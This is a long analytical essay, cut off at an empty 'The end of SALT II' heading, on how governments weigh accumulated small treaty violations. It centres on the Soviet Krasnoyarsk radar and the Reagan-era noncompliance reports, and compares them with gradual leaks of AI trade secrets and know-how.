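# Judging small violations together: from the Krasnoyarsk radar to the gradual leakage of AI knowledge

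## Why small violations can matter

When a government suspects another of breaking an agreement, its officials usually ask how much harm the breach could do. The answer guides their response, which can range from a private query to a public accusation, new weapons or withdrawal from the agreement. Many breaches are too small to justify any of these, and many suspected breaches are doubtful because the evidence also fits an innocent explanation. There is an old dispute in arms control over what a government should do when such cases accumulate. It grew out of nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and has returned over trade secrets and the know-how behind artificial intelligence (AI).

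In one case, the Soviet Union built a large phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not permit one. This type of fixed radar steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once. The physicist David Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, counted the radar as a clear-cut violation that would have given no militarily significant help in shooting down American missiles. In another case, an AI researcher leaves one company for a competitor, copying no files but remembering which training method worked and which ones wasted months. Such moves worry the industry enough that companies now use trade-secret suits as a weapon against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

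A satellite could photograph the radar, whereas the method is a few sentences in one person's head. Building the radar plainly broke a rule, but the Soviet Union gained little by it. The researcher may have broken no rule, since changing jobs is legal and a person's skill is hard to separate from an employer's secrets, yet the new employer may gain a good deal. Whether somebody broke a rule, how much they gained, and what the act shows about their intentions are therefore separate questions. Neither case alone changes the balance between rivals. A breach that poses no immediate risk on its own is called a marginal violation.

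### The significance threshold

Verifiers, the officials and analysts who judge whether another state is keeping a treaty, usually use a significance threshold, a size below which they consider a single violation too small to call for a response. One good reason is that no treaty is "100% verifiable", as Woolf (2011) told the US Congress in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, so a government that insisted on catching every violation could not sign any treaty. Another is that closer monitoring of a rival's forces also reveals things the rival legitimately wants to hide. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* describes Cold War negotiators looking for enough transparency to catch militarily significant cheating without making either side feel less secure.

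Allan Krass argued in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that a system sensitive enough to detect every minor infraction also produces more false alarms, each of which strains the treaty. Seismologists can calculate the probability that a network of instruments will detect an underground nuclear test of a given size. But deciding how high that probability should be requires political and psychological judgment, because the monitoring country may need 90 percent to feel reassured, while 30 percent may be enough to deter a cheat.

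Most small breaches change nothing. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, and a US presidential report of 1993 listed six Soviet violations of it. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers when they should have separated the two. Two missiles were found at a base that should have had none. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Over the same few years, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. Hafemeister attributed the six violations mostly to sloppiness and disputes over procedure. He was not neutral, having worked on arms control for the Senate committee that backed these treaties, but his explanation is hard to dispute on the facts given.

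Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, likewise distinguished late reports, faulty declarations and field commanders' mistakes from a material breach. In treaty law, a material breach violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and it entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty.

Harold Brown, US Secretary of Defense under President Carter, made the classic defence of the threshold when he testified for the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He argued that the Soviets would face a "double bind" if they cheated. Cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter militarily and hardly worth the political risk, and American intelligence would see any militarily significant cheating in time to act.

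The argument is strong for one large secret programme but weaker for many separate small acts, because the chance of noticing each act depends on its size, while the gain depends on their total. Suppose a violator commits forty small breaches, each with an independent 5 percent chance of discovery. The other side has about an 87 percent chance of discovering at least one, so secrecy will probably fail, as Brown would have predicted. But on average it will discover only two. If it judges each of those separately against the threshold, it will find both too small and do nothing.

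### From adequate to effective verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if US intelligence would detect, in time for an effective response, any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance. The Reagan administration rejected this standard. According to Woolf, its officials believed that the Soviet Union had shown it was willing to break provisions even when doing so created no military danger, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. They wanted "effective verification", which meant detecting both militarily significant violations and lesser ones that might need a political response. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, similarly urged Washington to consider the role of deception in Soviet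 strategy as well as the military significance of Soviet violations.

Yet when the administration had to defend a treaty of its own, its stricter term, "effective verification", set much the same standard as the formula of the 1970s. Paul Nitze, one of its senior arms control advisers, defined the term for senators during the 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. If the Soviet Union went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it early enough to "respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation", as quoted by Hafemeister. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the agency's deputy director, explained the President's standard in nearly the same terms. Nitze's definition added the idea of denying the violator its benefit but kept the earlier threshold of military significance.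 Secretary of State James Baker did not add a separate criterion for patterns of marginal violations until 1992.

In the SIPRI study, three years before Nitze testified, Krass had dismissed the change of adjective as little more than a semantic and symbolic device. He thought the real quarrel was about military doctrine, specifically whether a marginal advantage in nuclear weapons brings a marginal political advantage. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons serve mainly to deter their use by the other side, and that a country able to retaliate can ignore threats, will not worry if a rival with thousands of warheads hides a few more. But those who think a state can use even a modest lead to pressure its rival will want to detect every small addition.

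Krass found these beliefs behind three American schools of thought, a classification he took from an earlier analysis. The "substantive" school cared about military effect and was satisfied with Brown's double bind. The "legalistic" school held that every violation counts, because strict observance shows whether a partner can be trusted and because a state may be using small breaches to test whether it could get away with large ones. The "metaphysical" school presumed that the Soviet Union was cheating and saw even good compliance as a possible trick.

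Krass dismissed that last position because nobody can prove that no hidden violation exists. He also objected that the legalists, who treated a treaty as a contract, tended to leave out the legal tradition's requirement that an accuser prove the breach.

One proposal of the period shows how much the military and the public can differ over a threshold. It would have ended production of the material for nuclear explosives, and its supporters would have called it adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production greater than ten percent of the US stockpile over ten years. Krass noted that even one percent of the stockpile, the average amount per year, was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Turning the material into usable weapons in secret would have been much harder than making it, but Brown himself thought that a president who called such a margin adequate would end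 up on the front page of the *New York Times*. The proposal did have one merit, which was that its limit covered a decade, so the small yearly amounts would be added up and judged together.

Krass nevertheless favoured a threshold. In the SIPRI study's conclusion, he argued that only a standard of military significance could keep a verification system working, because judgements of political significance change with the administration. Three administrations reported good compliance with the SALT agreements, and the next issued a damning report based on the same evidence.

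SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the same study, also cited the Rush-Bagot agreement, which limits warships on the Great Lakes. The United States and Canada had both broken it repeatedly, sometimes in ways their contemporaries thought militarily significant, yet it was still in force after more than 165 years. This is good evidence that friendly countries can safely overlook violations, but its lesson for rivals is much less clear.

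The military test is still used. In a law journal note on New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Johnson (2025) argued that the United States should stop tolerating Russian interference with monitoring once Russia gains a "significant military advantage". But Krass's own scheme gives no definite response to marginal violations. He sorted violations by whether they were intentional and whether they were militarily significant, and listed a response for each combination. For intentional but insignificant violations, the entry in SIPRI's table is "Uncertain, depends on situation".

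### Three reasons to count a small violation

Small violations can matter partly because their effects add up. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned of "incremental violations" that could alter the military balance. An analyst can in principle check this claim by counting the violations and estimating how much the violator gains from each and how long the gain lasts.

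A small violation can also be evidence of intent. A single extra missile has no military significance, but the reason it is there can matter. The worst explanation is bad faith, which means entering or keeping an agreement while intending to break it. If the violator did act in bad faith, the other side has reason to doubt its every promise, including promises about much bigger things.

A small violation may also suggest that there are others nobody has detected, though it is easy to suspect more than the evidence supports. American sceptics during the Cold War liked to say that they had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. SIPRI's study rightly called this a tautology, since it would be true whatever the Soviets did. A detected violation, by contrast, is a sample, and how much it implies about undetected ones depends on how thorough the search was.

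These reasons can come apart, as an invented example shows. Two countries with thousands of missiles each agree to declare them all.

- Inspectors open one storage shed in ten, chosen at random, and find two undeclared missiles that a careless clerk left off the list. A rough estimate is that about twenty exist in all. There are probably more to find, but nobody meant to cheat and twenty missiles change nothing.
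- Inspectors open every shed and find two missiles, along with a minister's order to hide them. That is strong evidence of intent, with nothing left to find and no military effect.
- A hundred base commanders misread the rules and each openly keeps five spare missiles. Nobody is hiding anything or acting in bad faith, and the total is 500.

Real cases are rarely so clear. In early 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had transferred SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. There were 72 of them, few compared with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. The US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. But Hafemeister, drawing on the Senate's report, wrote that American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not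 want to discuss missiles that the United States shared with West Germany. The discovery therefore supports a suspicion of bad faith but does not prove it. American intelligence had also missed the missiles for some time, which is a reason to wonder whether it had missed others.

In AI, the relative weight of these reasons depends on what leaks. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Stealing them resembles building the Krasnoyarsk radar, because it is one large, identifiable act that can matter by itself. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished insights about how to design and train AI models, often short enough to state in a sentence. Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Algorithmic secrets can leak, and distillation can be carried out, in small portions, none of which would pass a significance threshold.

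Small leaks of know-how may not add up over time, because know-how can go stale in a way that a stored warhead does not. Ten secrets that leak in one year could therefore help a rival more than ten that leak over a decade. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Texas case in which a developer of self-driving trucks accused a firm founded by its former chief executive of taking, among other things, its methods for labelling road data. Such knowledge is expensive, but it may be worth considerably less to someone building with the next generation of machine learning.

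Inferring intent from the number of violations is no easier between companies than between states. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports Apple's allegation that at least eleven more former employees kept or used its proprietary information when they left for OpenAI, which Apple calls "misappropriation at the organizational level". OpenAI has since countersued (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). Eleven cases, if Apple can prove them, would show that a good deal of information moved. They would not by themselves show that OpenAI wanted it to, because a company that hires enough people from one competitor will take on some who kept things they should not have. To show a policy, Apple would need evidence of what OpenAI's managers asked for, or what they knew about and allowed.

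## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1972–1988

Whether the radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty depends on how the treaty dealt with radars in general. The Soviet Union's intent in building it is harder to determine, and American officials were still arguing about that five years after discovering the radar.

### What the treaty allowed

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in May 1972, each relied on its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. If one side had built a nationwide missile defence, the other would have doubted that ability and would probably have built more missiles in response. Article I therefore banned missile defences "for a defense of the territory of its country", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. It also banned laying the base for such a defence. Each side could still defend two limited areas, one around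 its capital and one around a field of missile silos, until a 1974 protocol cut this to one.

The ban on a "base" was largely about radars. A missile defence needs interceptor missiles, launchers, and radars that find the incoming warheads and steer the interceptors towards them. A country can keep interceptors in a warehouse, where satellites can't count them, but a big radar takes years to build and stands in the open. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, radars take longer to build than any other part of a defence, so a new one could be the first sign of an illegal network. Restricting radars was also meant to slow what arms controllers call breakout, in which a country that already has its radars leaves the treaty and quickly adds the rest.

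Both countries also wanted large radars for the legitimate purpose of warning of an attack, so the negotiators restricted where these could be built. Under Article VI(b), each country could place new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). A radar on the coast facing out to sea can detect incoming missiles, but it loses them once they have flown past. Podvig and Woolf (2019) pointed out in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that it therefore cannot track missiles over the country's interior or guide interceptors to them.

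Agreed Statement F, attached to the treaty, restricted all large phased-array radars above a certain power, with exceptions. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the American delegation's instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, listed five permitted uses. The directive is published in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States series. Such a radar could serve a permitted defence site, a missile-defence test range, or early warning from the country's periphery. It could also stand anywhere, facing any direction, if its purpose was to track objects in space or to verify treaties.

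Satellite photographs cannot show what a radar is for, and a radar that can track spacecraft can often track warheads too. In 1972 the two sides did not agree on any physical features to distinguish the types of radar. Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, thought this omission had given the Soviets their cover story for Krasnoyarsk.

### What the satellite found

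In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction in the Siberian forest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, work had already been under way for several years, and cloud and long northern nights had helped to hide it. This was a problem for the theory that a large radar gives years of notice, because some of that time had passed before anyone in Washington knew about the radar.

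The site had two main buildings, one to transmit and one to receive. One newspaper reported their height as ten storeys at one time and thirty at another. They stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast across Siberia, towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. Pointed that way, the radar would have closed a major gap in the Soviet network for detecting missile attacks.

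An early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk would have met neither requirement of Article VI(b), since the site was not on the periphery and the radar did not face outward. Krasnoyarsk was also not a permitted defence site or a test range. The only permitted purpose left was space tracking, which the Soviet Union said the radar was for.

### Three explanations

The angle of the antennas counts heavily against the Soviet account. A phased-array radar works best straight ahead of its face, and the faces at Krasnoyarsk were tilted to watch the horizon, where missiles would rise into view. A radar built for satellites would look higher. Soviet officials replied that the electrical axis of the beam could differ from the angle of the building. But according to the American instructions, the radar could not have watched Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, and it would have seen satellites in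 medium and high orbits only occasionally, a task other Soviet radars did better.

Those instructions were written to argue one side's case. But Podvig and Woolf report that Soviet officials had to concede in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints, that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. Their account draws on an interview with a Russian representative to the commission.

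Early warning explains the design much better. The radar pointed at the horizon, resembled others that the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars, and covered the gap in their network. Its location, however, was odd for an early-warning radar. According to the *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* in Foreign Relations of the United States, CIA Director William Webster said at a White House meeting in July 1988 that the Soviets really needed a radar on the northern periphery, but "it's all wasteland up there", so they had probably built as close to it as they could.

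The Soviets had legal alternatives. Two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job, according to the 1987 Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*. An American arms control specialist had told the paper in 1985 that a site on the periphery would have cost only somewhat more. If this explanation is right, the Soviet Union broke an important rule to save money and trouble. That would suggest the treaty mattered too little to Moscow, but it would not point to a secret plan for a national missile defence.

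Other Americans suspected such a plan and thought the radar was for battle management, which means directing interceptors at incoming warheads rather than just warning of an attack. Twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, argued this in a letter to President Reagan in June 1988. National Security Adviser Colin Powell passed it on with a briefing paper (Powell, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). The senators wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each of the twelve radars the United States had planned in 1969 for its own nationwide defence. It stood near important missile bases, which a defence might be meant to protect. The Soviets had also given up at least six minutes of warning by putting it so far inland, which seemed strange if they wanted only warning.

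The lost minutes are the strongest of these points, but Webster's explanation covers them, since late warning from the northeast was better than none. High power proves little, because any long-range radar needs it. The radio frequency is stronger evidence. Radars of this type worked at roughly 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern battle-management radars. Low-frequency radars are good at spotting missiles at long range, but they locate them less precisely, and nuclear explosions blind these radars more easily, which would have been a serious weakness during a nuclear war.

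Podvig and Woolf cite a 1985 *National Journal* article by Michael Gordon, which reported that the CIA doubted the radar was part of a missile defence. Three years later, Webster told the White House meeting that American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it could do battle management. The delegation's instructions, written that August, were more careful than the senators had been. They called it "at least an early warning radar" with the "inherent potential" to help a missile defence assess an attack, but left open what it was for.

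In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress and several of their staff tour the site and film the empty interiors. The visitors found shoddy construction, ordinary windows and an outside power supply, which one would not expect in a building meant to keep working under nuclear attack. According to Podvig and Woolf, the visitors largely agreed that the radar was unsuitable for battle management, the most alarming American explanation of its purpose. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites, the official Soviet explanation, and confirmed that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty.

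The physicist Michael Lewis suggested a possibility in between in the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985), that the Soviets might be hedging. They kept about 75 percent of their long-range arsenal on land-based missiles, and the United States was preparing to deploy a submarine missile, the Trident D-5, accurate enough to threaten most of those missiles. A radar well back from the border might survive long enough into an attack to help defend some missile fields, if Moscow later added interceptors and smaller radars. Even without these additions, it might give enough warning to launch the missiles before American warheads arrived.

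Lewis's theory is hard to confirm or rule out, because it requires only a wish to keep the option open. The physical evidence fits early warning best, and nothing at the site needs another motive to explain it.

### Thule and Fylingdales

Soviet officials objected in turn to the United States replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array radars. Neither site is on the periphery of American territory. The USSR delegation's *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) argued that the Thule radar could lawfully stand only on the periphery of the United States, facing outward, because it was well above the treaty's power limit and the Americans themselves said it was for missile warning.

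The United States replied that these were modernised versions of existing radars. Article VI(b) applied to radars deployed "in the future", so the old ones were legal. The article does not specify whether a new and much more capable radar at an old site counts as a modernisation or a new deployment.

Podvig and Woolf grant that the Soviet complaint appeared to have "some technical merit". The complaint is weaker when judged against the rule's purpose. A radar in Greenland or Yorkshire cannot follow warheads down to their targets in the American interior, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar covered thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory that it might have helped to defend. The Soviets tried to answer this point in their statement, arguing that American radars of the same type, working with one at Grand Forks in North Dakota, could form a base for a national defence. American officials were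 making much the same argument about the Soviet network.

Moscow mainly used the complaint for bargaining. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), written for the Soviet leadership in November 1987, recalled earlier proposals to mothball all three radars and drop the claims on both sides. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the treaty. The United States refused such trades because, as Ifft told a Soviet diplomat, it could not appear to make concessions to get a Soviet violation corrected.

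### From "almost certainly" to "material breach"

In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, one of seven compliance issues in a report summarised by the Reagan Library (1984). The summary noted that the treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere, which is presumably why the report said "almost". The next year's report dropped the qualification and said the violation went militarily "to the heart of the ABM Treaty". The senators quoted those words back to Reagan in 1988, but they also misremembered the 1984 finding as one of a "clear violation".

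Podvig and Woolf point out that the first accusation came shortly after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US missile defence programme that was incompatible with the treaty. His administration therefore had a motive to stress Soviet breaches. This is a reason for caution about American claims of what the Soviets intended, but it does not affect the evidence about where the radar stood or which way it faced.

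By 1988 both houses of Congress had voted almost unanimously that the radar was a violation, and nobody in the administration disputed it. The administration still had to decide whether to declare it a material breach. The radar rule was plainly important enough for a violation of it to qualify. According to Powell's briefing paper, the agencies' experts agreed that the ban on such radars was essential, because the radars took so long to build that their construction gave warning of a nationwide defence. The United States could already respond in any way the treaty permitted, so a declaration would matter legally only if Washington wanted to suspend some of the treaty's provisions.

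Reagan's advisers argued about this for 43 minutes on 6 July, and most of them favoured a declaration. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci thought that the only military explanation for the radar's location was an illegal one, and that the radar belonged to a "recurring pattern of radar construction". William Burns, who was to lead the delegation to the treaty review, wanted to use the threat of a declaration as leverage. Attorney General Edwin Meese gave the Soviets little credit for halting construction the previous October, arguing that a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again has still committed a crime. He described the question inconsistently, saying first that it was not political, later that it was political and not legal, and finally that it was a matter of fact.

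Supporters of a declaration also worried about precedent. Krasnoyarsk was about as clear a case as the United States could hope for, with a huge fixed structure in an obviously forbidden place. If this administration could not call it a material breach, they asked, how would a later one act on violations that were significant but less clear-cut? This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes governments will respond to an accumulation of small or doubtful breaches.

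The State Department opposed declaring the radar a "material breach" of the treaty. Deputy Secretary John Whitehead said that the aim was to get the radar taken down, and that the pressure already seemed to be working. Construction had stopped, and the radar was three to four years from operating. The arms negotiator Max Kampelman called "material breach" "magic words" that everyone would read as a first step out of the treaty. The State Department did not want to leave, partly because it judged the Soviets better placed to build defences quickly. Paul Nitze, who had defined effective verification for the Senate that same year, saw nothing to gain from the declaration. He expected that the Soviets would use the legal procedures to delay any American response for years, that the allies would object, and that the radar would still be standing.

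General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied something close to a significance threshold. He argued that nobody could know the radar's characteristics until the Soviets switched it on, and that the United States would still have plenty of time while they calibrated it. The construction had reduced warning time somewhat, but one radar added little to a breakout, and the Soviets could break out without it.

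The president's science adviser, William Graham, agreed with Herres about the radar's military value, accepting that "this one radar alone is not a problem". But he thought Herres was wrong to judge it separately from the other large Soviet radars. American delegates had been questioning that network, including the radars the treaty permitted, since before the United States found the one at Krasnoyarsk, because together the radars looked like groundwork for a national defence.

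Graham's argument had merit, but his other views made him a weak advocate for it. In a memorandum to Reagan that Powell forwarded in August, he also wrote that the aims of the treaty and SDI were "fundamentally inconsistent", and that the United States would have to find a way out of the treaty. A reader could reasonably suspect that he would have wanted the declaration whether or not the radars, taken together, justified it.

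Webster separated the questions most clearly. He gave the meeting an innocent explanation for the radar's location and reported the disagreement over battle management, but said he still considered the radar a material breach.

He was probably right on the law. The rule existed to protect warning time, and construction used up warning time whether or not anybody turned the radar on. But a legally sound finding was not necessarily useful. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* told Powell that reporters would ask what had prompted the declaration and what the United States meant to do next. Nothing had changed at the site, and no response was ready. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs might also have to tell Congress that the chiefs did not consider the radar militarily significant in its current state. Secretary of State George Shultz, travelling in Asia, sent word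 that a declaration would be "bad policy and bad politics".

In early August Reagan decided not to declare a material breach before or during the review. His order, *National Security Decision Directive 312* in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed for declaring one later. It also gave the Defense Department until 1 November to draw up proportionate responses, which the government was still looking for five years after the radar's discovery.

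### The failed review

The review opened in Geneva on 24 August. Burns telephoned Washington after his sessions, and the *Editorial Note* on the talks in Foreign Relations of the United States quotes the resulting messages. At lunch on the first day, Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, told him privately that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. Karpov offered to limit the angle of the beam with baffles, remove everything except the space-tracking functions, and let Americans inspect the result. That offer is hard to reconcile with the official claim that the radar's only purpose was space tracking.

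When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said that the Soviets might have to destroy the radar. In return he wanted a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty. By 30 August he was saying that he had no authority to promise to destroy the radar and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed doing so. Finally, he suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space.

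Washington told Burns to refuse because joint management would leave the radar in place, and the warning time that the treaty was supposed to protect would still be lost. For similar reasons, the United States demanded that the Soviets demolish the buildings and blow up their foundations. Removing the electronics was not enough for officials who believed that the Soviets could quickly refit an empty building.

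The talks ended on 31 August without a joint statement. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States said that there could be no new agreement on long-range or space weapons while the radar existed, and that it would have to consider declaring a material breach. A day later the Soviet delegation repeated that the station was for space tracking and complained about the demand to dismantle a radar "which does not yet exist". The Soviets were willing to dismantle the equipment if both sides agreed to observe the treaty "in the form in which it was signed in 1972". This condition was aimed at the Reagan administration, which had adopted a looser reading of the treaty that would have allowed more testing for SDI.

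Ifft reported that some American delegates were "full of undisguised glee" that the problem remained unsolved. He thought the two sides had missed an obvious deal, in which the Soviets would promise to dismantle the radar and both governments would say something positive about the treaty. The Soviet diplomat Yuri Roslyakov had told him on the last day that the radar was a stupid mistake. A week later, Roslyakov added that those responsible were dead, that Mikhail Gorbachev was not to blame, and that Moscow would not accept a solution that humiliated him.

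The Soviet government did not publicly admit the violation until 1989. Reagan never declared a material breach. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the finding, according to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

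## The charge of a Soviet pattern of violations, 1984–1988

The Krasnoyarsk radar was one of many issues in the six reports on Soviet compliance that President Reagan sent Congress between January 1984 and December 1988. Others ranged from germ weapons to the number of bombers leaving a factory. The fact sheet for the first report, published by the Reagan Library, already described "an expanding pattern of Soviet violations or possible violations". Alleging a pattern goes further than listing violations, because it claims that several separate violations, some of them only probable, show a single policy of violating agreements.

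The fact sheet added that known violations made Americans less secure indirectly, "by inducing suspicion about the existence of undetected violations".

### How strong the findings were

An interagency committee prepared the reports, and its members fought over them. In late 1984, TIME's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* quoted one participant who called the process a "blood-on-the-floor free-for-all". In a memorandum to Reagan, *Report on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, Carlucci, then national security adviser, partly blamed the "complexity and contentiousness" of the issues for another late report.

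The officials graded each finding by the strength of the evidence. They covered seven issues in January 1984 and had reached judgements on nineteen by February 1985. Reagan set out those judgements in a secret directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985). The last known grade for each main issue, as of December 1987, was as follows.

| Grade | Soviet activity |
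|---|---|
| Violation | Keeping a biological weapons programme and supplying toxin weapons for use in Asia; the Krasnoyarsk radar; missile-defence radar parts at Gomel; radioactive debris from underground tests; a second new long-range missile, the SS-25; encrypting missile-test data; hiding which launcher a missile belonged to; too many missiles and bombers in total; reusing old missile sites; poor notice of a 1981 military exercise |
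| Probable violation | Deploying the banned SS-16 missile; testing air-defence equipment together with missile-defence equipment |
| Likely violation | Nuclear tests above the 150-kiloton limit |
| "Evidently exceeded" or "inconsistent with" a promise | Building slightly too many Backfire bombers; basing Backfires in the Arctic |
| Ambiguous or insufficient evidence | Movable missile-defence components; fast reloading of missile-defence launchers; air-defence missiles that might stop warheads |
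| Compliant | Converting old missile submarines to carry cruise missiles; new radars on the periphery; modernising Moscow's missile defence |

None of these grades came with a percentage, so it is unclear how much less certain "likely" was than "probable". Many of the violations were of political promises rather than binding law. The United States had signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it, and both governments had said they would observe it anyway.

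Officials changed some grades when they learned more. They moved the SS-25 from a probable violation to a definite one after two years of test flights. In early 1985 they judged that building work at the old missile sites was not yet a violation, and they called it one only after the Soviets had used the sites to support the SS-25. They were less willing to revise a finding downwards. In 1986 the government looked into continuing reports of chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan and confirmed none, but it saw "no basis for amending" its conclusion that there had been such attacks earlier. The lack of confirmation could mean that the attacks had stopped or that they had never happened.

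According to TIME, the administration called the evidence inconclusive in three of its first seven cases, while various outside specialists considered it inconclusive in all seven.

### The "totality" argument

In the March report *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) made a detailed case for judging activities related to the ABM Treaty together. Besides the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, he wrote, the Soviets had begun building three more on the country's periphery, where the treaty allowed them. These would increase the number of such radars by 50 percent, and their coverage overlapped with that of existing ones. The Soviets were also modernising the missile defence around Moscow, which the treaty also allowed.

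The evidence about the other parts of a possible national defence was thinner. Soviet engineers had developed components that they could apparently set up at a new site in months rather than years. They had often run air-defence radars alongside missile-defence equipment, possibly to test whether weapons built to shoot down aircraft could also stop missiles. Some newer air-defence missiles might already have had that ability. The Soviets had also reloaded missile-defence launchers faster than before. Reagan concluded that the "totality" of these activities raised concerns that the Soviet Union "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory".

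Considering legal and illegal activities together made sense under this treaty. Article I banned a base for a national defence, and such a base could consist of parts that were each lawful. A government that judged each part separately might not notice the breach until the defence was ready.

Taken together, though, the findings were weaker evidence than their presentation suggested. Officials wrote that they had too little evidence to assess whether the air-defence missiles complied, but counted them towards the conclusion anyway. They ended all six missile-defence findings with the same warning about a national defence, based each time on the same collection of facts. They also inferred from the new radars' overlapping coverage that the radars were mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, which is what any early-warning radar does.

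In December, Reagan's next report, *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1987), strengthened the argument about the radars somewhat by adding that their layout closely resembled the design of Safeguard, an American missile-defence programme. It also added a new violation. In March 1987 the United States had seen parts of a missile-defence radar at an electronics plant in Gomel, about 550 kilometres from Moscow, where the treaty did not allow such equipment for any purpose. The Soviets had recently taken the radar apart at a test range. Officials thought it unlikely that the Soviets meant to defend Gomel, but they still included the radar parts among the activities suggesting a national defence.

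The conclusion barely changed as the list grew. In February 1985 officials wrote that the activities "suggest" that the Soviets "may be preparing" a national defence, and in December 1987, with Gomel added to the list, they used almost identical wording. Either they were reusing a set formula, or the new evidence had made little difference to what they believed.

### Vented debris and a few extra bombers

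The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 permits underground nuclear tests only if no radioactive debris leaves the country that conducts them. Debris from Soviet tests had crossed the border many times. Reagan acknowledged in March 1987 that these violations posed no calculable risk to health or the environment and had "no apparent military significance". But Soviet officials had refused to discuss them, and Reagan wrote that this refusal "calls into question their sincerity on the whole range of arms control agreements".

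The argument here rests entirely on the refusal. The refusal helps show how a treaty partner will handle complaints, which a country needs to know before signing a new treaty. But it is poor evidence of secret cheating. Other countries can detect debris that drifts across a border, so a government that wanted to deceive them would be unlikely to choose this method. Careless engineers and officials unwilling to admit a mistake would produce the same record. When two more Soviet tests leaked in 1987, the United States protested both times. The Soviet Union replied, though Reagan called its explanations "completely unacceptable".

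The other small case concerned the Backfire, a bomber that U.S. officials feared could reach the United States from Arctic bases. In connection with SALT II, the Soviet Union had promised to build no more than 30 a year. Reagan reported that it had built "slightly more" until 1984. Senator James McClure of Idaho put the figure at 32 to 36 a year in a list of violations he entered in the Congressional Record.

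If McClure was right, the Soviets built two to six extra bombers a year, or ten to thirty in the five years after they signed SALT II. Thirty would be an extra year of production, which anyone who judged each year's extra bombers separately would have missed. Even so, thirty bombers were few compared with the Soviet missile force. In *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1983), Senator Malcolm Wallop counted nearly 6,000 warheads on Soviet missiles that threatened American forces.

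The extra bombers are even weaker evidence of intent. A factory can overshoot its quota, and an American estimate that was slightly too high could have produced the same small excess every year. The excess also ended in 1984. Reagan wrote in 1987 that the Soviets had not corrected any SALT II violation that the United States had found. That did not include the bombers, because officials listed them separately from the definite violations.

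In his letter to Congress of 2 December 1987, Reagan rejected any significance threshold, writing that no treaty violation was a "minor matter". Six days later he signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union. He evidently did not think the pattern he alleged made new agreements pointless, as long as the United States could verify them.

### The end of SALT II

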